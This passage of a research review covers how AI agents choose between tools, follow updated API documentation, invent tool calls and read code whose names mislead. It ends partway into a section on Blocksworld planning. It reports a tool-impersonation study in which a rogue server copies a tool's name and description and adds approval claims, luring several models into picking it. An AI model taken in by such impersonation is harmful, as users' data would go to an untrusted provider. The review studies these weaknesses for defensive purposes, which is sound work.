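The experiments so far mostly changed only one part of a tool's definition. In *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani varied three parts in every combination. The user wanted to fetch a dataset and store it, and one server offered a suitable tool named `data_fetch_and_store`. A second server offered a tool with either the same name or an unrelated one. Its description copied the first tool's, copied it and added claims of approval and security, or described an unrelated function. Its inputs either matched the task or didn't. This gave 12 conditions, with 50 trials for each of five models.

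The table gives the percentage of trials in which a model chose the second server's tool. The figure in brackets is the percentage in which it asked the user instead. The intended choice was always the first server's tool.

| Name | Description | Inputs | Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.7 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Copied | Matching | 6 (94) | 100 | 84 (16) | 100 | 100 |
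| Unrelated | Copied | Matching | 0 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same | Unrelated | Matching | 0 (22) | 28 | 60 (22) | 12 | 40 |
| Same | Copied | Unrelated | 0 (22) | 0 | 0 (46) | 0 | 0 |
| Unrelated | Copied, with claims | Matching | 0 (22) | 50 | 42 (56) | 4 | 20 |

Giving a tool an unrelated name was enough to stop four of the models from choosing it, even though its description and inputs fitted the task. Anbiaee and colleagues got almost the same result with five different unrelated names. Names can therefore strongly influence the choice when only one of them fits, which Li and colleagues couldn't show because they paired clear names. Preferring the tool with the fitting name was also sensible, since the descriptions gave no reason to choose the other.

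In the case closest to a misleading name, both tools have the same name, which suits the request, and matching inputs, but the second tool's description is of some other function. An agent can tell them apart only by their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 5 never chose the wrong tool, GPT-5.4 chose it in 12% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it in 60%, probably because it often gave the descriptions little weight. When the second tool's inputs didn't fit the task either, Gemini never chose it, and only GPT-5.4 did, in 2% of trials. For several of these models, the schema was a better safeguard against choosing the wrong tool than the description.

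Claims of authority changed no model's choice on their own, but when the inputs also matched, four of the five models sometimes chose the tool with the claims, even though its name was unrelated to the task.

The scores of 100% should be read more cautiously. In that condition, the two tools had the same name and description and took suitable inputs, so a model had almost no basis for choosing between them. Three models still chose the second server's tool in all 50 trials. A preference for one position in the list would produce this result, and Anbiaee and colleagues don't describe rotating the order. The scores show that these models chose consistently, but not that the shared name attracted them.

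Claude Sonnet 5 asked the user what to do in 47 of those 50 trials. Half of the requests stressed the intended provider or a trusted destination, and the definitions didn't identify the provider, so asking was a reasonable response. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked in some conditions and guessed in others. GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3 never asked in 600 trials each.

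## Whether agents follow the documentation when a familiar API has changed

Software libraries often change after a model is trained, and a function may keep its name but take different parameters or return something else. Even with the new documentation in its prompt, a coding agent has to override what it learned from thousands of calls in the old form.

### One real change and how a model can get it wrong

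PyTorch, a machine-learning library, has a deprecated function, `torch.svd`, that splits a matrix into three parts. It still runs, but PyTorch's developers recommend using `torch.linalg.svd` instead. In an example from *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026), a model completed the same prompt three times and wrote `torch.svd` every time.

The new function returns V already transposed, with its rows and columns exchanged. Suppose a programmer wants to take a square matrix of real numbers apart and put it back together:

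```python
# Old call
U, S, V = torch.svd(A)
B = U @ torch.diag(S) @ V.T

# New documentation, in brief: use torch.linalg.svd.
# Its third result is already transposed.

# Wrong output: new name, old expectation
U, S, V = torch.linalg.svd(A)
B = U @ torch.diag(S) @ V.T

# Right output
U, S, Vh = torch.linalg.svd(A)
B = U @ torch.diag(S) @ Vh
```

The wrong version runs without an error, but it transposes the third part twice, so B usually differs from A. A test that checked only for the new function's name would count it as a success.

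A model that keeps writing `torch.svd` may have no information about the change, or it may have access to the documentation but never open it. Habit has overridden the specification only if the model reads the documentation and writes the familiar call anyway.

### 270 changes, with a note or with full documentation

Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, collected 270 API changes from eight Python libraries, including NumPy, SciPy and PyTorch. They used GPT-5 mini to find and classify changes in release notes published after December 2023, and two of the researchers checked the results by hand. The changes cover 45 deprecated or removed functions with a recommended replacement, 128 modified functions (those whose name, parameters or return type changed) and 97 new functions.

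The 11 models were GPT-4o mini and small open models from the DeepSeek-Coder, CodeLlama and DeepSeek-R1 families. Ashik and colleagues chose old models so that their training would have ended before the changes. Each model wrote a short program to demonstrate each updated function. In one condition, the prompt contained only a note about the change, for example that `scipy.histogram` is gone and `numpy.histogram` should replace it. In the other, the prompt also contained the function's full documentation.

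GPT-5 mini judged whether each program adopted the change at least partly, and its judgment matched the researchers' in 91.4% of 1,000 cases. Ashik and colleagues then ran the programs that had adopted the change with the matching version of the library. The table shows the results averaged over the 11 models.

| Kind of change | Adopted, note only | Adopted, with documentation | Ran, note only | Ran, with documentation |
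|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecated or removed | 59% | 95% | 46% | 77% |
| Modified | 77% | 87% | 44% | 58% |
| New | 88% | 97% | 38% | 64% |

The last two columns cover only the programs that adopted the change. Of all programs, about a third both adopted it and ran when the model had only the note, compared with about six in ten when it had the documentation. Poor results with the note alone are weak evidence that models act out of habit, because a model told about a new function but not its parameters has to guess them.

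When the models had the documentation, they scored lowest on modified functions. Ashik and colleagues suggest that small changes to a familiar function conflict most with what a model remembers. Deprecated functions were easier, perhaps because many of the replacements were older functions that the models already knew. But new functions usually have no old call to fall back on, and programs for them failed to run almost as often as programs for modified functions. Habit can therefore explain only a small part of these failures.

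Adding the documentation to the note didn't help every model. With the note alone, 94 of GPT-4o mini's 121 programs for modified functions ran (78%), compared with 87 of 124 (70%) when it also had the documentation. For CodeLlama-13B, adding the documentation reduced the number that ran from 44 of 105 (42%) to 17 of 119 (14%).

### Analysing first and checking afterwards

Asking the models to analyse the documentation before writing code raised adoption only from 92.9% to 94.3%, and the share of adopting programs that ran only from 66.4% to 67.9%. Ashik and colleagues then added a self-check, which told the model to confirm that the old function was absent and every argument was valid, and to rewrite the program if either check failed. That raised the two figures to 95.1% and 73.9%. The checklist named the likely mistakes, so some of the gain may come from the extra instructions rather than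 from rechecking the code.

Even with the documentation, the analysis and the self-check, 195 programs ignored the change or mixed old and new calls. Of these, 16.4% used only the old API, which is about 32 of the nearly 3,000 programs the models wrote, or roughly 1%. Another 12.3% of the 195 mixed old and new calls.

These figures probably understate the effect of habit, because failures in the largest category, omission, can also result from it. For example, GPT-4o mini was given the documentation for `numpy.unique_values`, a function introduced in NumPy 2.0. The right call was `unique_values = np.unique_values(array)`, but the model wrote `unique_values = np.unique(array)`, using the new function's name for a variable and calling an older function. Ashik and colleagues count this as an omission. In 43.4% of the failures to adopt modified functions, the program called the right function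 but ignored the change to its parameters, which habit would also produce. Still, all 195 failures make up less than 7% of the programs.

A further 781 programs adopted the change but crashed. Almost half of the crashes were unrelated to the change, 26.6% came from wrong parameters, and 16% came from code that treated the function as if it did something else, as in the PyTorch example. Not all of these errors come from following the old API. GPT-4o mini gave a new SciPy function the option `genz-malek`, which Ashik and colleagues class as invented, although it is one letter away from the real option, `genz-malik`.

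### Newer models that lack the documentation or don't open it

Recent models still make mistakes about changed functions without the documentation. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, with thinking switched off. GPT-5.5 averaged 92.3 on unchanged functions and 86.1 on changed ones.

In one of the tasks, the models filled in a missing call in real code. Giving them a description of the function without its name raised their accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points, but adding the library's version number did not raise it further. A version number helps only a model that remembers what changed in that version. When the models had to recall a function's full signature for a given version, generally 6% to 14% of the parameters they listed belonged to a different version. They had no documentation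 of the signature, so these errors come from gaps in their knowledge.

Google found that its own models had a much stronger habit, and that documentation had a much larger effect. Schmid and McDonald (2026), in *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills*, gave Gemini models 117 requests for programs that use the Gemini API. A program failed if it used one of Google's old software kits, but it didn't have to work to pass. Without help, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash each passed 6.8% of the time. The researchers then added a skill, a short package of instructions that an agent can open when it needs them, with links to the current documentation. Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate rose from 28.2% to 96.6%, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap*. The older Gemini 2.5 models gained much less. The results show that a recent model can stop using a very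 common call once it has current instructions.

But an agent may not open the documentation. Cipollone and colleagues point out that a model has no reason to look up a function if it doesn't know the function has changed. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* compares two ways of supplying documentation for new features of Next.js, a framework for building websites. Agents passed every test when an index of the documentation was in `AGENTS.md`, a file that stays in the agent's context. With the documentation in an optional skill, they passed 79% at best, and only if their instructions told them to use the skill. Without that instruction, they did no better than agents with no documentation.

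The Decoder's *A simple text file beats complex skill systems for AI coding agents* adds that agents ignored the skill in more than half of the cases, so many of the failures with the skill occurred because agents had not read it. According to Next.js' *Next 16.3 AI improvements*, the framework now writes a warning into `AGENTS.md` that begins "This is NOT the Next.js you know" and directs agents to the current guide.

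### Invented deprecations

Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, found far more resistance when they told models that ordinary Python functions no longer existed. Their method establishes what a model would do from memory before it introduces a conflict:

1. The model solves a programming task with no notice about changes.
2. The researchers pick a function from its answer and state that Python has removed it. In some prompts they also offer a replacement, whose name is the old one with `new_` in front.
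3. The model solves the task again, and the researchers check whether the old function is still there.

They tested three small Llama 3 models. The table gives the percentage of answers of each kind.

| Model | Removal only: kept the old function | Replacement offered: old function only | Replacement offered: new function only | Replacement offered: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 94.9 | 83.3 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
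| 3B | 84.4 | 75.8 | 9.4 | 3.7 |
| 8B | 82.6 | 52.2 | 25.7 | 13.8 |

Every prompt included the notice, so the models had the information. But the notice was a single false sentence, and a programmer would also doubt that Python had removed a basic function. Some versions avoided that problem by asking the model to imagine a language like Python with one difference, but the published totals combine these versions with the others.

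The quality of the evidence may explain why the models Ashik and colleagues tested, many of them equally small, followed changes so much more often. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) uses this explanation to reconcile two earlier studies of factual questions. In one, researchers swapped a name in a passage, and models still gave the answer they remembered 47% of the time. In the other, the contradicting passage was fluent and coherent, and models followed it 96% of the time. A full page of documentation is likewise more convincing than one sentence.

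How well a model knows the old fact also matters. Bae and colleagues gave the 8B model false statements about capital cities and Olympic winners. It accepted fewer than 1% of the plain statements about capitals but 77% of those about winners. Olympic winners appear much less often in training text. A model would therefore probably accept a documented change to a little-used SciPy option more readily than one to a basic Python function.

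### Detecting and steering the conflict

Bae and colleagues also looked for signs of the conflict inside the models. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations *h* at one layer and calculates

*P* = sigmoid(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. Probes trained and tested on programming tasks were right almost 100% of the time in most layers. That is less impressive than it sounds. Half of the prompts in the data contained a conflict and half did not, so the probe may only have learned to recognise a deprecation notice.

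A harder test was to train the probe on factual questions and then use it on code. The best accuracy was 80.65%, at one of the 8B model's 32 layers. Most other layers were close to 50%, no better than guessing, and choosing the best layer after seeing the results makes the method look better than it is. At one layer of the 3B model, the probe was right only 28% of the time. It had found a real difference at that layer, but the difference was reversed in code. These models seem to have no reliable general signal for a conflict between memory and prompt.

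The researchers then tried steering, which means changing a model's activations while it writes. They took the average difference in activations between prompts with and without a conflict, kept the part that lay along the probe's direction, and added or subtracted it. Steering towards the notice counted as a success if the old function disappeared, and steering towards memory did if it came back, whether or not the program worked. In the 8B model, using the probe trained on questions, steering towards the notice succeeded in 9.2% of the programming cases where the model otherwise hadn't followed it. Steering towards memory succeeded in 25% of cases, and the overall success rate was 12.6%.

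Steering a model more precisely, by adjusting a single attention head (a component that carries information between words), is also unreliable. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that heads that favour memory can switch to favouring the prompt when the conflict between the two changes slightly.

### Tools and arguments that nobody declared

Habit can also lead an agent to call a tool that isn't on its list or add an argument that isn't in the schema. Nemotron-3 30B, for example, called `read_file` when only a shell was available. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026) counted both kinds of error in ten hosted models. Each model saw ten tools and received 60 requests designed to provoke bad calls, once in each of two formats. In the first, the provider's interface steers the model's output towards the supplied schemas. In the second, the prompt describes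 the tools and the model writes its call as ordinary JSON text, with no restrictions on the output.

The 1,200 trials produced 322 bad calls, 94 with enforced schemas and 228 with free JSON. Only 37 of the bad calls named an invented tool, such as `wipe_disk`, and 34 of those were in free JSON. The other three came from two of the smallest models. Mistakes in the arguments were far more common. In 147 calls a value had the wrong type, such as "all of it" for an amount of money. Iyer doesn't count undeclared arguments separately, but they are among the remaining 117 to 138 calls, which also include missing arguments and arguments borrowed from another tool.

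Iyer concludes that larger models are no better, but this holds only for free JSON. The table gives the percentage of requests that led to a bad call.

| Model | Enforced schemas | Free JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62 | 55 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37 | 57 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 30 | 45 |
| Mistral-Large-3 (675B) | 17 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 13 |

With enforced schemas, the larger model in each family made about half as many bad calls as the smaller one. Claude Opus 4.8 scored zero partly because it made no call at all in 70% of those trials. The requests were designed to provoke mistakes and may have suggested tool names, so the rates don't show how often agents invent tools in ordinary work or whether the names came from training.

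*StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,398 runs of a coding agent on real software problems and found 9,595 calls, about 8% of the total, that relied on something that wasn't there. Most of these calls involved missing files or packages, while 17.5% made wrong assumptions about a function or other named item in the code, and 12.7% broke a tool's schema. The schema errors occurred in only 101 runs, an average of 12 per run, so in some runs the agent must have repeated such errors even after the harness rejected them. When the agent recovered from a failed command, it needed a median of three steps.

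More reasoning may not solve the problem. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), which tests whether agents refrain from calling tools when no suitable one is available, argues that improving a model's reasoning makes it invent tool calls more often.

### Telling ignorance, neglect and habit apart

Changing how an agent gets the documentation can separate the three causes, because each predicts a different result:

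| Condition | Doesn't know of the change | Doesn't open the documentation | Reads it but reverts to habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | Old call | Old call | Old call |
| Documentation the agent can open | New call | Old call | Old call |
| Documentation in the prompt | New call | New call | Old call |
| Model must state the new signature first | New call | New call | States the new signature, then writes the old call |

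Vercel's test compares the middle two rows. Ashik and colleagues' instruction to analyse the documentation first is similar to the last row, but they scored only the programs, not the analysis.

A test without documentation is needed to show that a model has the old habit at all. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* keeps only prompts for which the model writes the old call all three times. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *NovelAPIBench*, similarly keep only tasks that a model fails three times without documentation, then supply one kind of information at a time. For functions with a changed signature, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 61.2% of the tasks with usage examples alone and 71.4% with the signature as well. For entirely new functions, adding the signature raised the score by less than one percentage point. The model evidently used the new signature to correct what it would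 otherwise have written.

A model may not use the right documentation even when it is in the prompt. When Liu and colleagues supplied the five best matches from a search, the model did worse than when it had only the right function's documentation, even on tasks where the search had found that function. The other functions' documentation probably distracted it, which is a different problem from habit.

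When researchers invent a change to an API, a model can't already know the new version. *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (2025) gives Python's `heappush` a new required argument, `log`, and distinguishes programs that use the changed function from those that work around it. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) uses real changes to libraries. It drops any task for which GPT-5.4's solution works in both the old and new versions, since such a task can't show whether a model made an outdated call.

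Deprecated functions often still run, so running a program may not reveal that the agent used one. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) therefore scores each program twice, once accepting deprecated calls and once rejecting them. One adaptation method scored 74.4% when deprecated calls were accepted and 45.1% when they were rejected. For a method that retrieves documentation, the two scores differed by only 3.7 points.

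As with PIPE's counts of old-name calls, the content of the wrong answers matters as much as their number. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models passages from Wikipedia and copies in which fictitious names, dates and numbers replaced the real ones. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the passage, every model did worse with the fictitious copies. The wrong answers were rarely the real-world ones, so the models seldom fell back on what they remembered and instead found unfamiliar material harder to reason about.

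## Whether misleading names still mislead when the code is in view

An agent that doubts a tool's description usually can't check it against the code. When a model reads a program, however, it can see the code that determines what each function does. If the model still relies on a misleading function name, the reason can't be a vague or unreliable description.

### Swapped functions and swapped symbols

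In Python, the line `len, print = print, len` swaps the names of two built-in functions. After it, `print` returns the length of a list and `len` displays text. In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) put lines like this above 1,000 real functions from GitHub. For each function, they compared the original code that followed with a version that used the swapped names correctly.

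Every text-completion model rated the original version, which was now wrong, as the more likely one. In the OPT and GPT-3 families, larger models preferred it more strongly. In the CodeGen models, which had trained on code, the preference changed little with size. Chat models saw both versions and had to pick the correct one. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose correctly in under 4% of cases, and two Claude models in 10% to 18%. Random guessing would have been right about 50% of the time, so the familiar names were leading the models to choose the wrong version.

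A weakness of the completion test is that hardly anyone writes such a line, so a model that predicts text could reasonably continue it with ordinary code. This explains the chat results less well, because there the models were asked which program was correct.

Later models do better, though unevenly. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the formal rules of a small C-like language and asked for the final value of every variable in a program. One version of the language swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so `+` meant subtraction and `<` meant "greater than". Another replaced the familiar symbols with ones from a rare script. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 162 short programs, with the rules written in one of the two notations they tried.

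| Model | Usual symbols | Traded meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B, reasoning step by step | 77 | 2 | 48 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 100 |

Most of the models could read the rules, since they matched rules to descriptions almost perfectly, and they could also apply rules to symbols they had rarely seen. QwQ's collapse must therefore come largely from what `+` and `<` normally mean, although it scored 71% when the rules were in the other notation. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no trouble, but on machine-generated programs with a median length of 794 lines, its score fell from 69% to 39% when symbols swapped meanings. It also fell to 47% with unfamiliar symbols, so the usual meanings explain only part of that loss.

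*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) reports the opposite order. Across its models, the median loss on human-written programs was 19 points with traded meanings and 32 with unfamiliar symbols. The task may explain the difference, because an exit code is a single number, and a model that misreads one symbol is more likely to still be right than when it must give the value of every variable.

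### A function named `compute_max` that adds

The remaining studies leave the language alone and rename the functions and variables in a program. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, give `compute_max` as a misleading name for a function that sums. With a misleading variable as well, it might look like this:

```python
def compute_max(values):
    largest = 0
    for v in values:
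        largest = largest + v
    return largest
```

Suppose three readers have to summarise this function and predict the result of `compute_max([4, 9, 2])`:

| Reader | Summary | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Goes by the names | Finds the largest value | 9 |
| Follows the code | Adds up the values | 15 |
| Follows the code, but takes its summary from the name | Finds the largest value | 15 |

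The last reader would pass a test of predicted results but fail a test of summaries. Predicting the result for `[7]` would not distinguish the three readers, because the sum and the maximum are both 7.

Renaming a function `func0` and a variable `var0` removes the information in their names, so a reader who relies on names must either read the code or guess. As with random names in tool calling, a wrong answer in that case doesn't show that the reader would follow a false name over the code.

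### Names borrowed from another function

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) built a test called Face/Off, which renames the functions, parameters and variables in a piece of code without changing what the code does. Its four conditions, from easiest to hardest, use the original names, similar names, placeholders such as `func0`, and names borrowed from an unrelated function. They tested four general models, all from 2024 or earlier, along with a commercial text encoder and some smaller models that they fine-tuned.

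The models decided whether a description fitted a function, found code to match a description, summarised functions in one sentence, and completed unfinished ones. These are GPT-4o-mini's scores on the three tasks it took:

| Task | Original | Similar | Placeholders | Borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a description (% correct) | 88.3 | 84.7 | 79.7 | 67.9 |
| Summarising (word overlap with a human summary) | 17.8 | 15.3 | 14.4 | 13.7 |
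| Completing (% that passed tests) | 88.2 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 73.2 |

Every model scored lowest on every task with borrowed names. Placeholders had a less consistent effect, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 completed slightly more functions with them than with the original names.

Some of these losses are reasonable. A function's name is fair evidence of how an unfinished function should continue, and a summary scored on word overlap will score lower when the names no longer supply the right words. For a cleaner test, Shen and colleagues showed each model a function with two descriptions, its own and that of the function whose names it had been given, and asked which one fitted. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

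| Model | Original | Placeholders | Borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.8 | 81.4 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6 | 98.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0 | 99.0 | 76.1 |

Here a wrong choice is always the one that the false names suggest, so the models followed those names in 21% to 48% of cases. Three of them made almost no mistakes with placeholder names, so they could tell from the code alone what the function did, yet they followed the false names about a quarter of the time. All the models still followed the code more often than the names, though GPT-3.5 did so only narrowly.

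The misleading names also had a partial effect on the models' written summaries, which moved towards the function the names came from but stayed closer to the real one. In one completion task, a function that calculated a statistical measure of spread was renamed `even_odd_count`. Although its first line still averaged the numbers, GPT-3.5 continued by counting the odd and even ones.

Changing one function name lowered summary scores more than changing one parameter or variable name, even though a function's name appeared only about once in each piece of code. That is a bad sign for tools, since agents identify a tool mainly by its function name.

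Shen and colleagues also found a task where misleading names hardly mattered. They asked three models for the type of a variable, such as a number or a list, in 317 cases where the nearby code made the type clear. A misleading name changed accuracy by less than 3 points in either direction. This test was milder than the others because it altered only one name and left every other clue in place.

### Why prompting and fine-tuning left a gap

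On the summarising task, Shen and colleagues tried to help the large models by adding examples of renamed code to the prompt, or by telling the model that names might be unreliable and that it should replace them with placeholders before answering. Several scores on code with borrowed names improved, but none matched the scores on code with its original names.

They also fine-tuned three small models on code with placeholders. For one of them, CodeT5, the score on code with borrowed names rose from 11.7 to 15.0, but the score on code with the original names fell from 22.6 to 20.9. Training on an equal mixture of ordinary and placeholder code avoided that drop, but the score with borrowed names rose only to 12.3.

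The experiments don't establish why a gap remained. One likely reason is that a model trained on placeholders learns to manage without names but gets no practice at rejecting false ones. Shen and colleagues left names borrowed from randomly chosen functions out of the training because they don't form a stable target. Part of the gap may also be impossible to close, because accurate names contain information that the code lacks, and a model that ignored all names would write worse summaries of ordinary code.

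### Summarising code and predicting its output

Le and colleagues compared these two tasks directly. They used four renaming schemes: numbered placeholders such as `var1`, strings of lookalike characters, terms from another field such as `adrenaline_fd`, and misleading names such as `compute_max`. The programs came from ClassEval, which has descriptive names, and LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems whose solutions mostly use names of one or two letters.

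Renaming hurt summaries most where the original names had been informative. GPT-4o's score for summarising whole ClassEval programs fell from 87.3 to 58.7, while its LiveCodeBench score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1. With the original names, GPT-4o identified one program as the game Minesweeper. After renaming, it described the code line by line, mentioning grid updates and neighbouring cells but never the game. Such a summary is less useful but not false, so the drop mostly measures lost information.

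The pattern was different when the models predicted output. The next table shows the percentage of first answers that were correct, averaged across GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick.

| Names | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| Numbered placeholders | 81.4 | 83.5 |
| Lookalike characters | 75.8 | 76.3 |
| Terms from another field | 83.3 | 81.1 |
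| Misleading | 81.1 | 87.2 |

Lookalike strings did more harm than misleading names, which would not be expected if the models had predicted results from names. The lookalike strings probably did more because they are hard to tell apart while working through a program. The models were also instructed to go step by step, which makes it difficult to answer 9 for `compute_max([4, 9, 2])` from the name alone. With only 37 ClassEval and 96 LiveCodeBench programs, small differences between the naming schemes are weak evidence.

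Renaming shouldn't affect how well a model predicts a program's output, and Le and colleagues suspected that the original names helped models recall memorised answers. They gave the programs new inputs and counted how often a model answered with the result for the old input. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did this 13 times with the original names, 5 times with lookalike strings and 2 times with misleading names. Some of the loss after renaming may therefore come from models no longer recalling memorised answers, rather than from reading the code less well.

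A function's name can be enough of a cue for a model to recall a whole solution. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025), six models wrote functions from prompts with 90% of the text deleted. Their median pass rates stayed above 85% when the descriptive function name remained, but the median fell to 65% when the name was hidden too.

### Students and models on the same programs

People also use names as a shortcut when they read code. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) asked 50 computer science undergraduates to predict the output of short Python and JavaScript functions. The students could take notes on paper but couldn't run the code. Each student saw only one version of any given function, with original names, uninformative names, misleading names or a scrambled order of execution.

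Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, then gave the same functions to seven small models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the students and three of the models.

| Reader | Original | Uninformative | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 |
| Most experienced students | 40.5 | 44.0 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 |
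| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.6 | 23.4 | 12.4 |

The two strongest models, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B and SmolLM3-3B, lost almost no accuracy when the names became uninformative but lost 11 or 12 points when they became misleading. This is consistent with false names misleading the models. Most of DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B's loss came from JavaScript, where its accuracy fell from 58% to 38%, compared with a fall from 70% to 65% in Python.

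The students as a group lost only about 2 points in either case, which could be due to chance with about 120 answers per version. The most experienced students did best with misleading names (55.6%), and no model improved in the same way. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen suggest that experts rely on the code's structure. But the 55.6% probably comes from fewer than 30 answers, and these "experts" were undergraduates, so it is weak evidence of a difference between people and models.

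The design makes original names look less useful than they are, because every function outside the misleading version had the neutral name `myFunct`. The original version therefore kept only its informative variable names.

The students were accurate with the altered code but needed more time. They averaged 140 seconds with the original code and took about a minute longer with any altered version. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to the Stroop test, in which people are slow to name the colour of the ink when the word spells another colour. However, uninformative names also slowed the students, even though such names don't conflict with what the code does.

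### Confident errors

A wrong answer does more damage if the model seems sure of it. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen measured confidence by the probability a model assigned to the words of its answer. They counted an error as confident if that probability was at least one standard deviation above the average for that model and condition. This part of the study used 50 other programs and nine models, none with more than 8 billion parameters.

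Confident errors were most common when the false names were far in meaning from the originals and the model's uncertainty was concentrated on the names as it wrote. In those cases, accuracy was 21% and 10% of answers were confident errors, compared with 32% and 5% when both measures were low. When only one measure was high, confident errors were slightly more common than when both were low, but accuracy didn't fall.

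The increase in confident errors is less certain than the fall in accuracy, because 10% of that group is only eight answers. Misleading names also had no consistent effect on the models' confidence in their wrong answers, raising it on 24 programs and lowering it on 26 compared with uninformative names. Models specialised in code mostly became less confident, while two reasoning models from DeepSeek mostly became more confident.

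The human study recorded time and accuracy but not confidence, so the comparison can't show whether false names make people confidently wrong, or whether this happens more often to people than to models.

### Recognising algorithms without their names

*Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (Neumüller, Boll and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that models get a good deal of information from code's structure. The researchers asked GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x22B whether pieces of real Java code implemented one of seven well-known algorithms, such as bubble sort or binary search, and then repeated the test with random names in the code.

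With random names, the models still found 84% to 88% of the implementations. GPT-4o mini and Mixtral found 4 or 5 percentage points fewer than with ordinary names, while Llama found 4 points more. All three raised fewer false alarms. Mixtral's positive answers were right 76% of the time, up from 59%, and GPT-4o mini's were right 65% of the time, up from 60%. Neumüller and colleagues suggest that ordinary names had misled the models, for example when a method named `sort` did something other than bubble sort.

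This fits the Face/Off results better than it first appears to. Random names don't contradict the code, and three of Shen and colleagues' four models were also nearly perfect at choosing a description when the code had only placeholders. Models from the same period could read the code and still be misled by a false name beside it. The Java result shows that this also happens with names programmers chose in earnest. It may overstate how often this happens, because the collection's makers searched for code that looked like these algorithms, which would turn up many methods with suggestive names.

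There is less evidence on stronger models. Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, found that Claude Opus 4.6 overrode wrong names in every test on readable code, though he ran each test only once. When the model had to restore scrambled code, it often kept the wrong names, even though its comments described the operation correctly in 15 of 17 such runs. The third reader of `compute_max` behaves the same way, getting the sum right but still calling it a maximum.

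## Planning problems and games built with misleading names

A model that misreads a function gives one wrong answer, but an agent that misjudges what an action does plans its next steps from a mistaken view of the situation. Planning problems and games are good places to look for such misjudgements because they require a chain of actions, and a program can check whether the chain works. The action names correspond to tool names, and the rules, which set out when each action is possible and what it changes, correspond to the specification.

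### One problem in two vocabularies

Blocksworld is a classic AI planning problem in which a hand rearranges blocks using four actions. It can pick up a block from the table, put one down on the table, stack the block it holds on another, or unstack a block from the one below. It can hold only one block at a time and can't take a block that has another on top.

Mystery Blocksworld, which Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps these rules but renames the actions and the facts about the blocks. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where picking up becomes `attack`, putting down `succumb`, stacking `overcome` and unstacking `feast`. A block with nothing on it is "province", a block on the table is "planet", a block in the hand is "pain", and an empty hand is "harmony". "A craves B" means that A is on top of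 B.

Suppose A is on B, B is on the table, and the goal is to have B on A. The plan has the same four steps in both vocabularies:

| Step | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | New facts | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack A from B | `feast` A from B | pain A, province B | The hand holds A, and nothing is on B |
| 2 | Put down A | `succumb` A | province A, planet A, harmony | A is on the table with nothing on it, and the hand is empty |
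| 3 | Pick up B | `attack` B | pain B | The hand holds B |
| 4 | Stack B on A | `overcome` B from A | B craves A, province B, harmony | B is on A with nothing on it, and the hand is empty |

The rule for `feast` requires "A craves B", "province A" and "harmony", and all three hold at the start. A reader who had never heard of Blocksworld could check every step this way. A conventional planner, a program that searches for a plan by applying the rules, does equally well with either vocabulary.

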